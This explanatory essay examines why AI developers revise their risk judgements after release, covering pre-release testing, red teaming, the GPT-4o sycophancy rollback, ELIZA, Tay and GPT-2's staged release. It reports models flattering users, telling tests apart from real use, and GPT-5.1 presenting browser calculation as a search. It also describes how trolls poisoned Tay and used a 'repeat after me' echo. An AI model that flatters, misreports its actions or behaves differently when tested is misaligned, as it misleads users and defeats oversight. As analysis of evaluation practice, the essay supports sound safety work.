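# Why AI developers change their minds about risk after release

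## How developers judge risk before release, and what counts as a change of mind

On 25 April 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, announced an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and wrote that it had "improved both intelligence and personality". On 27 April he called the new personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", a remark that Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman pulls the plug on ChatGPT-4o's sycophantic update* quotes alongside the announcement. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

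Reversals like this one have a long history in artificial intelligence (AI). Developers have found out after release that something they thought safe was dangerous, or the other way round. This has happened with chatbots, recommender systems (software that chooses and orders the posts or videos each user sees), language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it) and AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves with tools such as a browser). Release, or deployment, means putting a system into use by people, or in surroundings, that its developers do not control. Pre-deployment evidence is anything known or measurable before release that bears on how the system will behave or how people will use it. Much of the argument over these cases is about whether developers could have learned the same thing sooner from such evidence.

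### The checks before release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the GPT-4o announcement, gives a fairly full account of how the company vets an ordinary chatbot update. Other large developers use much the same tools.

Testing before release starts with offline evaluation, in which testers run the model on a fixed set of prompts, with no live users, and score its answers. OpenAI's sets cover mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the company treats the scores as a proxy for how useful people will find the model. Other sets measure safety, and poor results on some of these can block a release. In spring 2025, the sets that could block a release dealt mostly with harm that a malicious user might attempt. OpenAI also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. It also measured hallucination (the confident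 invention of facts) and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to stop a launch.

Scores on such a set reflect only the harms its builders thought to look for. Each prompt also normally goes to a model with no memory of earlier exchanges, whereas a real user's chatbot may draw on months of them. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 users of Google's Gemini to paste prepared prompts into their own accounts, then sent the same prompts to the same models offline, with no account attached. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93% of the offline answers and 35% of the answers from users' accounts. This gap doesn't measure the effect of memory alone, because a consumer chatbot also gives the model instructions that a bare query lacks, and a difference in company recommendations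 is not a measure of danger. But the researchers also put other people's chat histories in front of 514 exam questions. On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, then gave at least one answer that had not appeared in ten offline runs.

A model can also score well on benchmarks and still behave badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, cites an experiment in which models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to those of more reliable models. Newer models can often distinguish tests from real use, which may change how they behave when tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classed almost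 all of the traditional test material as a test, compared with 5.4% of real traffic.

After the model has been scored, experienced staff talk to it without a script and report whether it seems helpful, respectful and in line with the company's published rules for model behaviour. OpenAI calls this a "vibe check". The staff can notice a fault that nobody has named yet, but a handful of experts cannot tell whether an odd reply reaches one user in ten or one in a million. They are also poorly placed to discover what happens to someone who confides in a chatbot every night for a month. Their impressions are not numerical, so they carry less weight in a meeting where all the other evidence is in percentages.

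Red teaming is a hands-on test in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail or do harm, so that the developer finds the faults before release. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), company staff choose the areas of risk, recruit outside specialists in those areas, and give them a version of the model, an interface and instructions. The testers return prompts and the model's answers, each with a category and usually a severity rating. People testing GPT-4o's speech mode unexpectedly found that the model sometimes imitated the user's own voice without being asked.

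Red teaming is limited because someone has to set its scope beforehand. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour, and a chemist hired to look for dangerous recipes is unlikely to report that lonely users are growing attached to the product. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue more generally that red teamers look for flaws in the model and overlook harms that arise from interactions between models, users and their surroundings. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in or close to red teaming in China and similarly found that subtler risks to vulnerable users stayed invisible until after release. The sample is small and from one country, and more than half of those interviewed had under a year's experience, though their inexperience may be part of why the risks were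 missed.

*Reality Check* (2025) describes one remedy: inviting members of the public to test as well, since they try uses that experts do not consider. Even so, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's failure to find a risk does not show that the risk is low. OpenAI says it reserves red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new product features, so a routine update may be released without it.

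In an A/B test, some real users get the new version while others keep the old one. The developer compares the two groups' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two answers side by side, and how much they use the product. The result is an average of what people liked over a short period, so a harm that users enjoy will count as a success. The test will miss harms that take months to appear or that fall on people other than the user. In its first explanation of the GPT-4o update, quoted by CTV News, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

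A trial of a new version can also miss rare harms simply because too few people take part. Suppose 10,000 people try it and none comes to serious harm. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (with no cases among *n* people, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*). In a product with 100 million users, that would be about 30,000 people. The calculation also assumes that someone would have recognised and counted any serious harm, which tallying thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings does not do.

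Staged release makes the trial longer. The developer gives a small group access first and widens it as evidence comes in. OpenAI released GPT-3, its 2020 language model, as a private beta, and OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) lists the controls it used, including reviews of proposed uses, quotas and pilot studies. Staged release provides richer evidence than a rating because it includes incidents and patterns of use over months, but that evidence covers only early users. Someone who joins a waiting list with a project in mind is unlikely to use the system as a bored teenager or an organised fraudster would, and some effects appear only once most of a school or a market uses the same system. Some developers go further and treat release itself partly as a way to learn about risk, a policy known as iterative deployment.

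### Revisions, and who reports them

A revision is a change in a developer's stated view or practice on a risk. It is upward if the developer now considers the risk greater and downward if it considers the risk smaller. OpenAI revised upward in May 2025, when it wrote that problems with a model's personality should be able to block a launch, as other safety risks do. An earlier revision was downward. In March 2022, OpenAI reported that it had recently ended the waiting list for GPT-3 and related models because it had become more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

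Of those two examples, ending a waiting list was a change in practice, which anyone could check by signing up, while the announcement about personality was only a change in what the developer said when it appeared. A developer has changed its practice when it adds a test that can stop a launch, removes a training signal, restricts a feature or delays a product. An apology or a promise does not count until a step like these follows. When an organisation adopts a policy without carrying out the practice that should go with it, organisational researchers call this "policy-practice decoupling", a term Ren and colleagues apply to red teaming. The AI industry's record gives some reason to look for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

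Most of what outsiders know about a revision comes from the company that made it, so the evidence is incomplete and biased. The company holds the test results, internal messages and usage data, and chooses what to publish. It also writes for customers, regulators and possibly a court. Ren and colleagues note that firms have strong reputational reasons not to disclose what their red teams find. OpenAI's post on the GPT-4o update is unusually frank, but it omits the scores from the offline evaluations and the number of people in the A/B test, and it presents its diagnosis of the training as an "early assessment".

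Such accounts are still useful if the reader considers whether each statement is convenient or embarrassing for the company. A company has an interest in believing that nobody could have foreseen a fault. OpenAI also admitted that its own testers had misgivings, which is more credible because it raises the question of why the company went ahead. Even embarrassing admissions need some caution, because admitting a small failing can draw attention away from a larger one. An account gains the most credibility from evidence outside the company's control, such as users' saved conversations or a visible change in the product's behaviour.

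### From hazard to decision

For a lesson to arrive before release, four things have to happen in order:

1. The hazard is observable, meaning that some test the developer could feasibly run would show it.
2. Someone runs that test, or notices the hazard in some other way.
3. The person who decides on the release hears of it.
4. The decision changes, and the developer delays, alters, restricts or cancels the release.

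Each step depends on the one before it, so modest losses compound. If each of the four steps succeeded 80% of the time, the lesson would make it through all four only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

Where the chain breaks explains why a lesson was missed. If it breaks at step 1, the lesson was *unobtainable* because no feasible test would have shown it. If it breaks at step 2, the lesson was *not sought*, meaning a feasible test existed but nobody ran it. If it breaks at step 3 or 4, the lesson was *not heeded*, meaning the evidence existed but did not change the decision. This last label covers both a memo that never got past a manager and one that the chief executive read before launching anyway. Those two cases need different remedies, but they are often hard for outsiders to tell apart. A single release can fail in more than one way. In April 2025, OpenAI's release checks included no test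 for sycophancy (a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests), and the company overrode testers who felt that something was off.

Whether a developer could feasibly have learned of a risk before release depends on the methods available at the time. In January 2026, Sheahan argued in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, on OpenAI's research blog, that some "unknown unknowns" inevitably arise only under the full range of real use. Five months later, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which Sheahan wrote with Williams and colleagues, described taking conversations from an older model's users and having a newer model write the next reply. Applied retrospectively to GPT-5.1, the method would have revealed a novel fault before release, in which the model used its browser as a calculator and presented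 this to the user as a search. A lesson that seemed impossible to learn before release one year can therefore count the next year as one the developer did not seek. The method still relies on evidence from real users, because it needs conversations with a previously released model.

Hindsight makes a vague warning that was not acted on look like stronger evidence of a bad decision than it is. Testers voice doubts about many releases, most of which turn out well, but people remember the doubts that came before a failure. Judging the decision fairly requires knowing how often the same testers raised similar false alarms, and companies do not usually publish that.

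### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about them while the technology can still be changed. They seldom know in time. As Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) puts it, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could predict what it would do to the air. Decades later the pollution was well known, but whole economies had grown up around the car.

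Collingridge called this hardening entrenchment. Other technologies come to depend on the first, so changing it means changing many others. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that entrenchment is also political, because groups with an interest in the technology form around it and resist control. Collingridge advised giving up on long-range prediction and preferring decisions that are *corrigible*, meaning that mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo.

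By that standard, the software side of a chatbot update looks almost ideal, since OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous version of GPT-4o. But a rollback does not undo what people have already done on the chatbot's advice, or the habits they have formed. And a developer that publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

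Croy raises a more serious objection. Being ready to correct mistakes costs money, especially for monitoring, and a developer who could predict nothing would not know what to monitor or how much to spend. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. Corrigibility therefore depends on the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. Croy avoids the dilemma by denying that ignorance is ever all or nothing, arguing that most technologies allow some prediction and that the useful work is finding out how much.

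Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that in Collingridge's view the knowledge needed to avoid a big mistake may concern a whole class of similar decisions, even when experience with the particular technology is missing. Croy gives the example of the electric car in 1990. People could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast those of the car in 1908, because they had lived with cars for most of a century. Similarly, a chatbot released in 2025 followed almost sixty years of earlier chatbots.

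## ELIZA: a chatbot whose users surprised its author

The first of those chatbots was ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in the mid-1960s. A user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and the program typed back a reply, usually in the manner of a psychotherapist. In 1976 Weizenbaum wrote that people's reactions had startled him. He had published on the subject three times before then, so readers can compare this account with his earlier writing.

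### Keywords and templates

*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) described the program in enough detail for others to copy it. The program had two parts: general code for rearranging text, and a separate script of keywords and rules for a particular kind of conversation. ELIZA became famous for its DOCTOR script, which imitated a therapist. The largest script anyone had tried by 1966 had about 50 keywords.

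In the conversation that Weizenbaum printed as an example, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The script in his appendix shows how the program arrives at its reply:

1. The program scans the sentence from left to right. It reaches the comma without finding a keyword, so it discards "Well".
2. It swaps first-person and second-person words, which leaves "your boyfriend made you come here". The original "my" is also a keyword, so the program goes to the rules listed under it. If a sentence contains several keywords, the one with the highest rank wins.
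3. It tries the *decomposition rules* for that keyword, which are templates for splitting up a sentence. The first template needs a word with the tag "family", such as "mother", and "boyfriend" has no such tag. The second is (0 YOUR 0), where each 0 stands for any number of words. It fits, and splits the sentence into nothing, "your", and "boyfriend made you come here".
4. It applies a *reassembly rule*, a recipe for building a reply from the pieces. The first one here is (YOUR 3), meaning "your" followed by the third piece, so the typewriter prints YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE. The next time this template fits, the program moves on to the next recipe, which delays repetition.

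The program also stores a reworked copy of some sentences containing "my". Much later in the same conversation, the user types only "Bullies", which matches no keyword. ELIZA then retrieves the stored sentence and asks whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. It looks like the remark of a therapist who remembers what she said earlier. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) points out that this was the only real continuity in the dialogue, since every other reply depended only on the previous line. When the program finds no keyword and has no stored sentence, it falls back on phrases such as "Please go on".

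Weizenbaum had ELIZA imitate a therapist because a therapist can "assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". He modeled it on therapists of Carl Rogers's school, who encourage patients to keep talking, largely by repeating their own statements back to them. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. The user therefore supplies the knowledge that the program lacks, and the programmer doesn't have to store it. Weizenbaum noted that the replies got worse very quickly once a user stopped acting as a patient.

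### What Weizenbaum wrote, from 1962 to 1976

Weizenbaum's first article on the subject, "How to Make a Computer Appear Intelligent", appeared in the trade magazine *Datamation* before ELIZA existed. It described a simple strategy for gomoku, a board game. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) reprints the article's sour opening, in which Weizenbaum says that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool some observers for some time. He proposed measuring the program's success as the percentage of observers fooled, multiplied by how long they fail to catch on. He added that programs so complicated that their own authors lose track of them "obviously have the highest IQ's".

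By 1966 ELIZA had real users, and Weizenbaum reported that some subjects "have been very hard to convince" that it was not human. He didn't say how many, or how anyone had tried to convince them. He also wrote that "a certain danger lurks there", meaning misplaced trust in computer output. People were increasingly making important decisions based on what computers printed, and if they so readily credited ELIZA with understanding, they might credit other programs with judgement. He did not mention users becoming attached to the program. His remedy was explanation, because he thought that once someone had described a program's workings plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away".

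In 1967, Weizenbaum described his secretary's reaction to ELIZA. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" Weizenbaum presented this as good news, evidence of "the success with which the program maintains the illusion of understanding".

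In that paper, he complained that DOCTOR hid its misunderstandings. He wrote that people sometimes do this out of politeness, but that it would not work as a general policy. He had already replaced the original program with one designed to reveal what it lacked. When a user gave the radius of a ball and asked for its area, the new version asked whether to treat the ball as a circle, and then as a sphere. This change can hardly have been a response to alarm about users' feelings, because the 1966 paper had already called for it on the ground that a program must expose its gaps if people are to fill them.

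Weizenbaum expressed alarm in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), which *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) quotes at length. He says he was startled by "how quickly and how very deeply" people became emotionally involved with DOCTOR. He retells the story of the secretary, which he had offered in 1967 as proof of success, but now as a warning. He writes that he "had not realized" that a very short exposure to a fairly simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

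Other writers named this phenomenon the "Eliza effect". IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* credits Weizenbaum with the term, but Berry and Ciston say it came later. They quote the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who in 1995 defined it as people's readiness to read far more understanding than is warranted into words that a computer has strung together.

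### How much of this was a surprise?

Many people thought ELIZA was cleverer than it was, which can't have surprised Weizenbaum, because he had written a formula for creating that impression in 1962. *A Turing Test Passed*, a typescript in the Computer History Museum's archive, tells a story from Daniel Bobrow of Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a research company near MIT. One Saturday morning, a vice president of the firm went to the computer room hoping to use the machine for a demonstration, typed at a terminal running a version of ELIZA, and thought Bobrow was writing the replies.

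People still sometimes make such mistakes after sixty years of familiarity with computers. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people hold five-minute conversations with a human and a machine at the same time, then decide which was the human. Participants chose ELIZA as the human 23% of the time. They chose GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from that year, 73% of the time when the researchers instructed it to adopt a humanlike persona.

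The secretary was a different case, because she never believed that anyone was on the other end. She would score zero under the *Datamation* formula, yet she was the one who wanted to be alone with the typewriter. Her reaction also counts somewhat against the 1966 claim that explanation dispels the magic, though watching a man program for months is not the same as having the rules explained. So the claim that Weizenbaum was surprised holds up in a narrow form. He had expected people to be deceived, but apparently hadn't expected people who knew the truth to become involved anyway. Even so, he had raised the possibility as a question in 1966, when he proposed telling subjects that they were communicating with a machine and finding out what the conversation then led them to believe about it.

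The anecdote is far too weak to support a claim of "delusional thinking." A woman typing something personal while her employer reads over her shoulder has an ordinary reason to ask him to leave, and would probably do the same if she were writing in a diary. Weizenbaum had also set up the conversations to be personal. He reported in 1967 that he told first-time users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to drop the role. Some of the emotion he saw may have come from users following these instructions.

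People also interpret answers this way when no computer is involved. In the late 1950s the sociologist Harold Garfinkel invited people to put yes-or-no questions about serious personal problems to a supposed counsellor over a microphone. The answers were random, but Garfinkel reported in *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) that the participants made sense of them and often felt sure what the counsellor had in mind. They believed that a person was answering, so the experiment can't show how people treat something they know to be a machine. It does support Shrager's view that ELIZA relied on a habit of interpretation that people use in every conversation, rather than on an error.

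### Doubts about the record

There is little evidence of what ELIZA's users felt, and some of it was edited. Berry and Ciston, members of a group that studies ELIZA's archives, compared versions of the famous conversation about the boyfriend. In a printout dated 22 March 1965, the user says "He's right" when she agrees that she is unhappy, and she hopes to get along with her father. In the 1966 paper, she says "It's true", and the parent is her mother. The archive also holds hand-edited copies. The researchers think Weizenbaum probably assembled the published text from several conversations.

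They also found that later writers had treated the "young lady" of the printed dialogue and the secretary who wanted privacy as the same woman, which may or may not be true. For a time the researchers wondered whether either had existed, or whether one was a composite or a running joke at MIT. They note that Weizenbaum enjoyed fooling people and then revealing the trick. They concluded that a secretary had used the program, and in August 2024 they added that they were fairly certain of her name. That makes the incident more credible, but only Weizenbaum's account of it seems to have been published. Retellings have also made the secretary's request more forceful. She asked in 1967 whether he would mind leaving, but IEEE Spectrum's version says she "insisted".

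Better evidence comes from a two-part study by Michael McGuire, Stephen Lorch and Gardner Quarton, psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School. The first part, *Man-machine natural language exchanges based on selected features of unrestricted input*, was published in 1967. The subjects typed to Weizenbaum's own version of ELIZA, running a slightly different script called YapYap. In a conversation between two people, both sides vary, so it is hard to say who caused what. Shrager explains that ELIZA's rigidity held one side fixed, which let the researchers test hypotheses about how the human side behaved. They found disputes over the computer's supposed intelligence a nuisance that might distract from this work.

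Printouts from the experiment survive among Garfinkel's papers. According to Team ELIZA's *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, they are the only known examples of real people talking with the original program. Running the YapYap script again reproduces the old replies exactly, so these transcripts can be checked, unlike the one about the boyfriend. But the researchers were studying communication and did not try to find out whether talking to ELIZA helped or harmed anyone, or made them more attached to it.

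### Psychiatrists who drew the opposite conclusion

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford and a friend of Weizenbaum's, wanted to use programs like ELIZA with patients. He had worked in a large state mental hospital where, according to the radio programme 99% Invisible, patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month. In 1966 he and two colleagues proposed a computer system for psychotherapy that could handle "several hundreds of patients an hour" (quoted in The Open University's *A very brief history of AI*, 2024). For someone with his experience, it was encouraging that people would confide in a machine so readily, because many of his patients would otherwise get hardly any therapy.

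Weizenbaum's first answer to Colby, in the 1967 paper, was mild. He wrote that psychotherapy was not his field, that the technique might conceivably lead to something therapeutic, and that unsolved technical problems would delay its use with real patients for a very long time. He did not object in principle. By 1972 his tone had changed. In an interview with the writer Pamela McCorduck, which Berry and Ciston quote, he recalled psychiatrists around Cambridge who had "continued to bombard me" with praise and urged him to develop the program for clinical use. He called them "instant converts". The Massachusetts General group, by contrast, had been cautious about using ELIZA with patients and had helped him "guard against the other guys".

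This account of two camps comes from Weizenbaum, who by then belonged to one of them. In its published work, the hospital group treated ELIZA as a research tool, which is at least consistent with his account.

Both sides accepted that people would open up to a program that understood nothing. They disagreed about whether a patient needs to be understood or only to feel understood, and about whether a sham listener is worse than none. A trial could have settled part of this by comparing patients who used such a program with patients who had only the usual monthly appointment. Without one, each side could read the users' enthusiasm as support for what it already thought about therapy. The disagreement has returned with today's chatbots, which some users come to depend on for comfort.

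### Why the lesson came late

Of the three explanations for a missed lesson, *not sought* fits ELIZA best. The finding required only a typewriter, a few volunteers who knew that they were talking to a program, and someone to ask them afterwards what it had been like. Weizenbaum had listed suitable experiments in the 1966 paper. Shrager, who argues that ELIZA was always meant as a platform for such research, describes a signed outline in the MIT archives for a companion paper on how people come to believe that they have been understood. Weizenbaum never finished that paper and never ran the experiments. The discovery did not depend on releasing the program, since the secretary made her request in his own workplace.

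There is also some case for *not heeded*. Shrager thinks it very likely, from the insistent tone of the 1966 introduction, that Weizenbaum had already seen people talk intimately to ELIZA before he published it. If so, he had the evidence and took it as a sign that the program worked. He certainly took the secretary's request that way a year after publication. The published accounts don't suggest that she behaved any differently in the 1976 version, but by then his attitude to the psychiatrists who hoped to treat patients with such programs had changed. He already knew of Colby's plans in 1967, so the plans alone can't explain the change, but the continued urging he complained of in 1972 may have influenced him more than any user did.

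By then Weizenbaum had no control over the program. Almost as soon as the 1966 paper appeared, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at BBN, wrote his own version from the published description, and it spread to other laboratories over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 a hobbyist magazine printed another version, a couple of pages long, for owners of the new home computers to type in. The copies people knew were descended from DOCTOR, and Weizenbaum's redesigned ELIZA, which admitted what it didn't know, reached almost nobody.

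## Misuse that differed from the forecasts: Tay, GPT-2 and GPT-3

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within a day some users had deliberately got it to post racist abuse. Microsoft had underestimated how people would misuse its system. In 2019 OpenAI made something closer to the opposite mistake with GPT-2, a language model that it held back for fear of propaganda and fraud. As far as the company could tell, hardly anyone then used it for either. With the next model, GPT-3, OpenAI prepared for influence operations (organised, covert attempts to sway public opinion) and also found people using it to advertise dubious medical products.

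### Tay

Tay imitated the conversational style of a 19-year-old woman. According to Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls*, the bot used people's replies to refine how it talked. Its website advertised this as a benefit: "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets" (quoted in International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*).

Peter Lee, the Microsoft executive who published an apology two days after the launch, said the company had built filters, run user studies with a range of groups, and stress-tested the bot under various conditions before releasing it. By his account, the stress tests were meant to make talking to Tay a good experience. Finding out what people could make Tay say if they tried is a separate task that needs different testers.

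Microsoft also had experience with XiaoIce, a similar chatbot it had released in China in 2014. About 40 million people were using XiaoIce when Tay launched. Santa Clara University quotes a New York Times report that users often turned to it after a broken heart or a lost job, and often told it "I love you". Motherboard noted in its coverage of the apology that XiaoIce had never received the kind of abuse that Tay did.

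XiaoIce's 40 million users were enough to reveal very rare faults, but only those that its users' behavior would trigger. These users had come for company, on an internet that the Chinese state censors, and someone who goads a chatbot on their own phone gets little for the effort. Tay's replies on Twitter were public and carried Microsoft's name, so anyone who got it to praise Hitler could show the result to the world. XiaoIce's record was therefore poor evidence of how American pranksters would treat Tay, and another 40 million users of the same kind would not have improved that evidence.

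Within 24 hours of its release, Tay was denying the Holocaust, and Microsoft took it offline. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) explains that trolls deliberately tweeted offensive phrases at the bot, "effectively poisoning its dataset". The Verge reported at the time that Tay posted many of its worst tweets simply because users told it to "repeat after me".

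Lee conceded that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about this one, and he took full responsibility for failing to foresee it. He also argued that nobody could predict every misuse of such a system without learning from mistakes, often in public. That is generally true, but it does little to excuse Tay's release. One tester could have found the echo in minutes. The learning fault would have taken longer to find, though perhaps not much. A dozen people could have spent a few days feeding slurs to a private copy while colleagues checked whether the slurs turned up in its conversations with others. This test would not have predicted how fast a crowd on Twitter would organise, but it could have shown Microsoft that the bot was unfit for release.

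Tay is therefore a fairly clear case of a lesson *not sought*. Some doubt remains because Lee never said exactly which weakness the attackers used, and Microsoft may have had hostile testers who happened not to try it. Lee said Tay would return only when Microsoft was confident that it could "better anticipate malicious intent".

### GPT-2 and the nine-month release

Solaiman and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, used Tay as their standard example of the harm that unskilled people can do with an AI system. OpenAI had already announced GPT-2, on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model on 8 million web pages to predict the next word. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training) and could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company imagined people using such models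 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages (emails that trick people into giving away passwords or money). It therefore withheld the full model, a precaution Microsoft had not taken with Tay, and published a version about 8% of the size. It called this an experiment and admitted it was "not sure that it is the right decision today".

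Many researchers were sure that OpenAI was wrong to withhold GPT-2. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported the day after OpenAI announced the model that academics who studied language processing had reacted largely negatively, complaining that it was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract press coverage. EFF, a digital rights group, objected that OpenAI had hinted at danger without providing evidence. Fortune (2025) recalled the suspicion of a publicity stunt when a former OpenAI policy lead accused the company of misrepresenting the lessons of GPT-2.

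OpenAI then released the model in steps:

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version (parameters) | Share of full size | OpenAI's stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Larger versions might produce deceptive or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a similar model |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Little sign of misuse, and many useful applications |
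| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Still little sign of misuse, and text only slightly more convincing than the previous version's |

In November OpenAI described staged release as its original plan. In its February announcement, it had promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. The term "staged release" first appeared in the May update, which MIT Technology Review treated as a change of stance. The difference matters a little, because improvising a sensible policy under criticism shows less foresight than planning it.

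During those nine months OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had previously spread disinformation or organised hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues grouped potential misusers by skill, from curious amateurs, through programmers who could build a spam tool, to well-funded groups such as state agencies. On the forums they found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no sign of anyone writing the code to do it. These people showed little understanding of the technology, and their discussions seemed to follow press coverage of the model and had declined by mid-May.

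Outside researchers studied the unreleased versions under legal agreements, and their findings were less comforting. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain of the non-profit Politiwatch asked people how credible they found news stories written with GPT-2. The full model's stories scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter one. Readers who noticed factual errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist texts, and it produced consistent propaganda for each ideology.

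Detection did not help much either. OpenAI built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. If it also misclassified 5% of human writing, a site with a million human posts a day would wrongly flag 50,000 of them. OpenAI had estimated in August that a detector would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate in real use.

So the studies largely confirmed that GPT-2 could do what OpenAI had feared. In the August post announcing the 774-million version, the company wrote that some of these results made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models". It released that version anyway because it saw almost no misuse and because others could copy the model. When it released the full model in November, it added that this model was only slightly more persuasive than the 774-million version, scoring 0.19 points higher. That comparison makes sense because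 nobody could withdraw the earlier version, but it leaves out the larger gain of 0.65 points between the 355-million and 774-million versions.

By November the company had lowered its estimate of the threat from less skilled groups, which Solaiman and colleagues described as "not as immediate as we previously thought". This revision concerned when such groups would act and did not address what states might do. Solaiman and colleagues knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

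OpenAI had to release GPT-2 to see that people would decline to misuse it, but it could have discovered one of their reasons beforehand. It reported in its February announcement that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects and did worse on obscure ones. A spammer would therefore have needed staff to throw out the failures. If OpenAI's employees had spent a week trying to run a mock spam campaign, they would probably have learned how much labour the model saved, which their forecast depended on.

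### Clark's verdict after five years

Jack Clark, who co-wrote the February announcement, later helped found Anthropic, a rival developer. In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) concluded that all the misuses the announcement had listed did happen, but mostly much later and with much better models, and that they had so far done less damage than he had expected. The list left out what was probably the most disruptive use of language models, producing low-grade text to make money online, which did not require malice.

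Clark thought the forecasters erred partly because they had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, when few organisations had OpenAI's skills and money. Misuse at scale came after companies built interfaces that anyone could use. Solaiman and colleagues had partly anticipated this in 2019. They warned that easy-to-use tools could let unskilled people misuse the technology, and they expected someone to build a public interface for generating text in bulk.

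He also thought that OpenAI had run too few experiments. Its comparison of synthetic news articles with real ones provided some evidence for the debate, but it had nothing comparable to support its warning about impersonation. He suspected that withholding GPT-2 had led more people to build copies because they wanted to prove OpenAI wrong. There is some support for this, since one group of students published a replica partly to show that it could be done. But another student, Connor Leahy, planned to publish a copy and changed his mind after talking to researchers.

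Even if an embargo had worked at first, it would not have lasted long, because training became much cheaper. By Clark's generous estimates, training a model like GPT-2 cost about $100,000 in 2019 and $500 in 2024. He still endorsed one proposal from the original announcement, that governments should monitor how AI spreads and what it can do.

Clark wrote partly to explain his growing doubts about licensing laws and other strict AI regulation, and GPT-2 suits that argument well. But it is only one case, and the model was weak. Even a forecast that comes true five years late would have been useful to anyone who spent those years preparing.

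### GPT-3: guarding against propaganda

In June 2020, OpenAI itself released the public interface that Solaiman and colleagues had expected. Its API (application programming interface) let other companies' software send text to GPT-3 and receive text back. OpenAI (2020) said this made misuse easier to control than with GPT-2, because the company could cut off a customer but could not take back a downloaded model. Before an application went live, OpenAI's reviewers asked who would use it, how open-ended it was, and what its developer would do about abuse.

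*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists a broad range of possible misuses, including misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent essays and abuse of legal processes. It also reports that OpenAI had monitored the forums since GPT-2 and found no successful attempts at misuse. Professional threat analysts told the company that they saw no change in the operations of state-backed groups. The paper plausibly attributes the lack of interest to the models' unreliability, since someone would have to read everything a disinformation bot produced even if only 1% of it were nonsense.

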